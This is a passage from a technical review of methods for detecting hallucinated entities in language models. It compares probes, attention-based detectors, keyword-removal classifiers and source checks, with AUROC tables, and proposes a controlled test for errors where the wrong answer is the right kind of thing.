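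In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what such probes rely on, using 12 models and four sets of questions. They blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's verdict on the answer changed. Some verdicts changed, so they depended on information from the question. Others did not, and these also stayed much the same when the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its reply alone. These question-independent verdicts were more common for less popular subjects, on which the models were also less accurate.

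A probe whose output does not depend on the question can't be checking whether the entity fits the subject. It may have learned that certain answers are usually wrong, such as "actor" from a model that gives it as a default occupation. This reasoning may not hold when a reply repeats information from the question. In the paper's example, the reply says that the capital is Columbia and mentions the South Carolina State House, so a probe could check the fact without the question. It could not do so with a one-word answer such as "Pickleball".

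The same study also has evidence that some of the probe's verdicts do depend on whether the answer matches the subject. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of another question, which made the answer wrong. The probe's verdict changed far more often in cases where it had depended on the question. A probe may therefore catch a mismatched entity when the subject is well known, but not when the model is guessing about someone obscure.

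Luo and colleagues also used the distinction to improve detection by adjusting the attention between answer and question according to which signal the probe was likely to use. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on a set of real search queries.

### Attention to the subject

Since factual recall depends on attention to the subject's name, weak attention to it should be a warning sign. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, built a detector on this idea. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy, such as being the director of a certain film. The detector estimates

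P(constraint satisfied) = σ(w · A + b)

where

- A lists how much attention each head in each layer pays to the constraint, measured at the last token before the answer;
- w and b are weights that the detector learns from answers labelled right or wrong;
- σ is a function that converts any number into a probability.

The researchers tested three Llama 2 models on more than 40,000 prompts and trained a separate detector for each relation. The table compares the AUROC of three signals in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Subject popularity was available only for some relations.

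| Question | Attention | Probability of the answer | Popularity of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Performer of a song | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Director of a film | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Location of a headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |

This detector makes its prediction before the model writes an answer, and it uses only the amount of attention, not the information that the heads copy. It therefore predicts that recall will fail rather than recognising a wrong entity. It partly measures familiarity, since attention also predicted basketball players' popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. But it did better than popularity alone, so attention must carry other information too. It would probably miss many false associations, which Cheang and colleagues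 found hard to distinguish from correct answers using attention to the subject.

One test comes close to separating the kind of answer from the specific entity. The prompt asked for a Nobel Prize winner born in a certain city, and the researchers trained one detector for the prize and another for the birthplace. If the category is "Nobel Prize winner", a laureate from the wrong city is a right-category error. The 70-billion-parameter model met the prize condition in 74% of its answers and the birthplace condition in only 16%, so most of its answers named laureates born elsewhere.

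| Llama 2 model | AUROC, won a Nobel Prize | AUROC, born in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 13B | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 70B | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The detector for the kind of person worked better in the two smaller models and worse in the largest, so there is no consistent pattern. Neither column isolates right-category errors. The birthplace detector had to flag everyone from the wrong city, whether or not they had won a Nobel Prize. Scoring it only on answers that named real laureates would come much closer to isolating them.

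Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a single detector on a mixture of relations, and it did about as well as the separate ones. But they tested it on new questions about the same relations, so the result does not show that it would work on a relation it wasn't trained on.

### Wrong entities in long answers

Real replies often run to several paragraphs and mix right and wrong details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. To label the training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the names, dates, citations and similar details in each reply and look them up on the web. They counted a detail as hallucinated if the search did not support it or found too little information to decide.

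This rule labels some true but obscure details as errors, so a probe could score well partly by flagging anything rare. The labelling process also makes ordinary mistakes. In a check on 100 passages with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The adapted probe uses LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights along with the probe.

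| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on many topics | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long answers about health | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Even the best of these probes would raise many false alarms. On long answers, when set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported entities, it catches about 72% of the hallucinated ones. In a set of replies with 1,000 entities, 100 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 72 hallucinated entities and 90 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

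These probes are best suited to invented entities, but right-category errors often involve real ones. For example, Sydney is a real city, and calling it Australia's capital is wrong only about how the two are related. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such an error may leave no single entity to flag, although their labelling process sometimes marks a whole phrase instead. The TriviaQA result is more relevant because a real but incorrect name counts as an error on that test.

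They trained their main probes partly on TriviaQA questions, which could have inflated that score. But in a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of those trained on TriviaQA. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with probes trained only on short answers scoring about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

The probes also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. When a model reads another model's answer, its internal states don't contain the other model's uncertainty, so the probe must use something else, perhaps the reading model's own knowledge or signs in the text. Probes on larger models did better, which fits the explanation that they use the reading model's knowledge, but the adapted versions also had more trainable parameters.

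As a practical test, the researchers stopped Llama whenever a token's score passed a threshold and had it say that it didn't know. This reduced wrong answers to short factual questions, but a meaningful reduction also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

### Errors that the model repeats

Consistent errors are harder to detect than guesses. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise several patterns of answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Each probe had to separate one pattern from all the others, so these are not ordinary error-detection scores. But they suggest that a consistent wrong answer looks much like a right one in the model's internal states.

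Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, designed a detector for consistent errors that occur even though the model can recall the relevant facts. In their example, a musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars, and the choices are Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The second clue rules out Clapton, but a model chose him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record label more strongly with him. The detector works as follows:

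1. Measure how much more probable the chosen answer is than the alternative.
2. Neutralise each keyword in the question in turn, and record how this preference changes.
3. Remove an influential keyword and repeat the second step with the remaining ones.
4. Give the measurements and some of the model's internal states to a classifier, which has learned from answers labelled right or wrong.

Neutralising a keyword changed the preference by an average of 0.45 when the answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right, so a keyword's influence alone is not a sign of error. Whether the preference reverses is more informative. If "Warner Bros. Records" misled the model, removing it should let the All-Stars clue decide the answer, and the preference should switch to Stewart. If the model correctly chose Stewart because of the All-Stars, removing that clue would leave only a record label that fits both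 musicians, so the preference should weaken without clearly reversing.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B. Each question in ScientistQA, a dataset by Hu and colleagues, offers a choice between two similar scientists. The second column covers cases where separate questions had shown that the model knew the relevant facts.

| Detector | ScientistQA, all | ScientistQA, facts known | TriviaQA |
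|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on internal states | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| MiniCheck, a check against supplied text | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Nearly all ScientistQA errors are right-category errors by design, so the first two columns effectively show how well detectors catch them. Semantic entropy did little better than chance, although it can catch a right-category error like the one about sotorasib. Its success seems to depend more on whether the model repeats the error than on whether the answer is the right kind of thing.

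The keyword measurements account for only part of the detector's success. When Llama had learned the facts, a classifier that used only internal states for the two candidates already had an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the measurements raised it to 0.91. They helped more in a Qwen model, where the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.85.

The measurements were also more useful on new material. Tong and colleagues trained the classifier on scientists and tested it, without retraining, on athletes, musicians and buildings. Adding the measurements raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90 for Llama and from 0.63 to 0.83 for Qwen. This is some of the better evidence of transfer between kinds of entity, but the new questions still offered two candidates in the same format. When the classifier moved from TriviaQA to a reading-comprehension test, its AUROC for Llama fell from 0.95 to 0.71.

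Needing two candidates seriously limits the method on open questions, where another language model has to suggest the alternative. If that suggestion is also wrong, removing a misleading keyword can't reveal a switch to the right answer.

Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by probable cause. They first tested whether the model favoured the correct facts in a separate set of questions, then asked the original question six more times. The percentages are shares of the wrong answers, and a few answers didn't fit any of the groups.

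| Probable cause | Probability of the correct facts | Wrong answers in six attempts | ScientistQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Below 25% | Any number | 5% | 48% |
| Missing knowledge | 25% to 75% | Any number | 43% | 37% |
| Distraction by the prompt | Above 75% | 5 or 6 | 35% | 11% |
| Unstable answer | Above 75% | 2 to 4 | 15% | 2% |

A model can repeat the same wrong answer whether the error comes from wrong knowledge or from distraction, so asking again won't tell the two apart. Tong and colleagues suggest using an outside source to catch wrong knowledge and keyword removal to catch distraction, but their TriviaQA result doesn't fit this advice well. Only 11% of the errors there were labelled as distraction and 48% as wrong knowledge, yet keyword removal scored 0.95 and the check against supplied text only 0.82. The classifier may be detecting a more general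 sign of error, or the labels may be a poor guide to the real causes. The researchers describe the labels as patterns of behaviour rather than proven mechanisms.

### When the model reasons first

Asking a model to reason step by step usually makes it more accurate, but it can make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors with and without such prompts, across different models, datasets, reasoning styles and ways of judging correctness. AUROC was lower with the prompts in 440 of the 768 comparisons (57%).

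Their multiple-choice tests show the effect more clearly. On one set of science questions, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the answer's probability became worse at detecting errors, with its AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.77. After reasoning, the model gave high probabilities to many of its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

Reasoning most weakened the detectors that ask a model to state its confidence. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer and said it had relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 without reasoning to 1.0 with it. Methods that compare repeated answers were less affected, because the model still occasionally gave the correct film, *The Kentuckian*.

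Some of the fall in AUROC may be a selection effect. If reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect, the remaining errors will be harder to detect on average, even if reasoning hides no signs of error. Scoring detectors only on questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning would remove most of this effect. Cheng and colleagues give one such example, in which a model wrongly said both times that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. The detector's score was high without reasoning but only average with it, so reasoning probably does hide some signs of error.

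### Checking an outside source

A reliable outside source can reveal a right-category error however confident the model is. If the source lists Canberra as the capital of Australia, then Sydney is wrong, even if the model would answer "Sydney" a hundred times.

On ScientistQA, this worked well in good conditions, where MiniCheck received the full profiles of both scientists after the model had answered. It reached an AUROC of 0.99, the best score on the full set, when it compared the two candidates, but only 0.81 when it assessed the chosen scientist alone. Many questions contain clues that fit both scientists, so showing that the clues fit the chosen scientist is weaker evidence than showing that they fit that scientist better than the other.

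Those profiles contained the facts the questions were about, but ordinary sources may not. A page may name only the category, as in the study by Rayeed and colleagues. A search may also find nothing, or the checker may misread the results. The web-based labelling by Obeso and colleagues missed about a fifth of the planted errors.

Checking everything is also slow, since a single sentence can contain many claims, each of which may need several searches. Running a probe takes very little time in comparison, and its output could be used to choose which details to look up. But the errors it missed would go unchecked, including many of the confident ones.

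### A direct test

None of these studies scores the same detector separately on right-category and wrong-category errors. The Nobel Prize test comes closest to separating kind from entity, and the ScientistQA errors are almost all of one kind. To test this directly, researchers would ask a model open questions about many relations, after fixing the expected category of answer for each relation. They would sort the wrong answers by whether they fit that category, count invented names separately, and compare each group of errors with correct answers about the same relation.

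Several controls would show what the detector responds to:

- Matching right and wrong answers by the popularity of the subject would stop a detector from succeeding just by flagging unfamiliar names.
- Matching them by the model's probability would do the same for low confidence.
- Making each answer correct as often as it is wrong would stop a probe from learning that "actor" is usually a mistake.
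- Testing on relations that were absent from training would show whether the detector transfers.

If the score for right-category errors fell to about 0.5 after the first two controls, the detector had been measuring familiarity or confidence. A score that stayed high would mean it was detecting something about the wrong entity itself.

Wrong-category errors may be too rare in current models to give a reliable score. Ambiguous prompts such as "was formed in" would produce more, but not all of them would be real errors. Researchers could instead supply the model with answers, for example by putting "basketball", "tennis" or "March" after the same question about Michael Jordan. This would hold the subject and relation constant and provide as many errors of each kind as they needed. They would still need to repeat the test on the model's own mistakes, because a model may process its own answers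 differently from those it is given.
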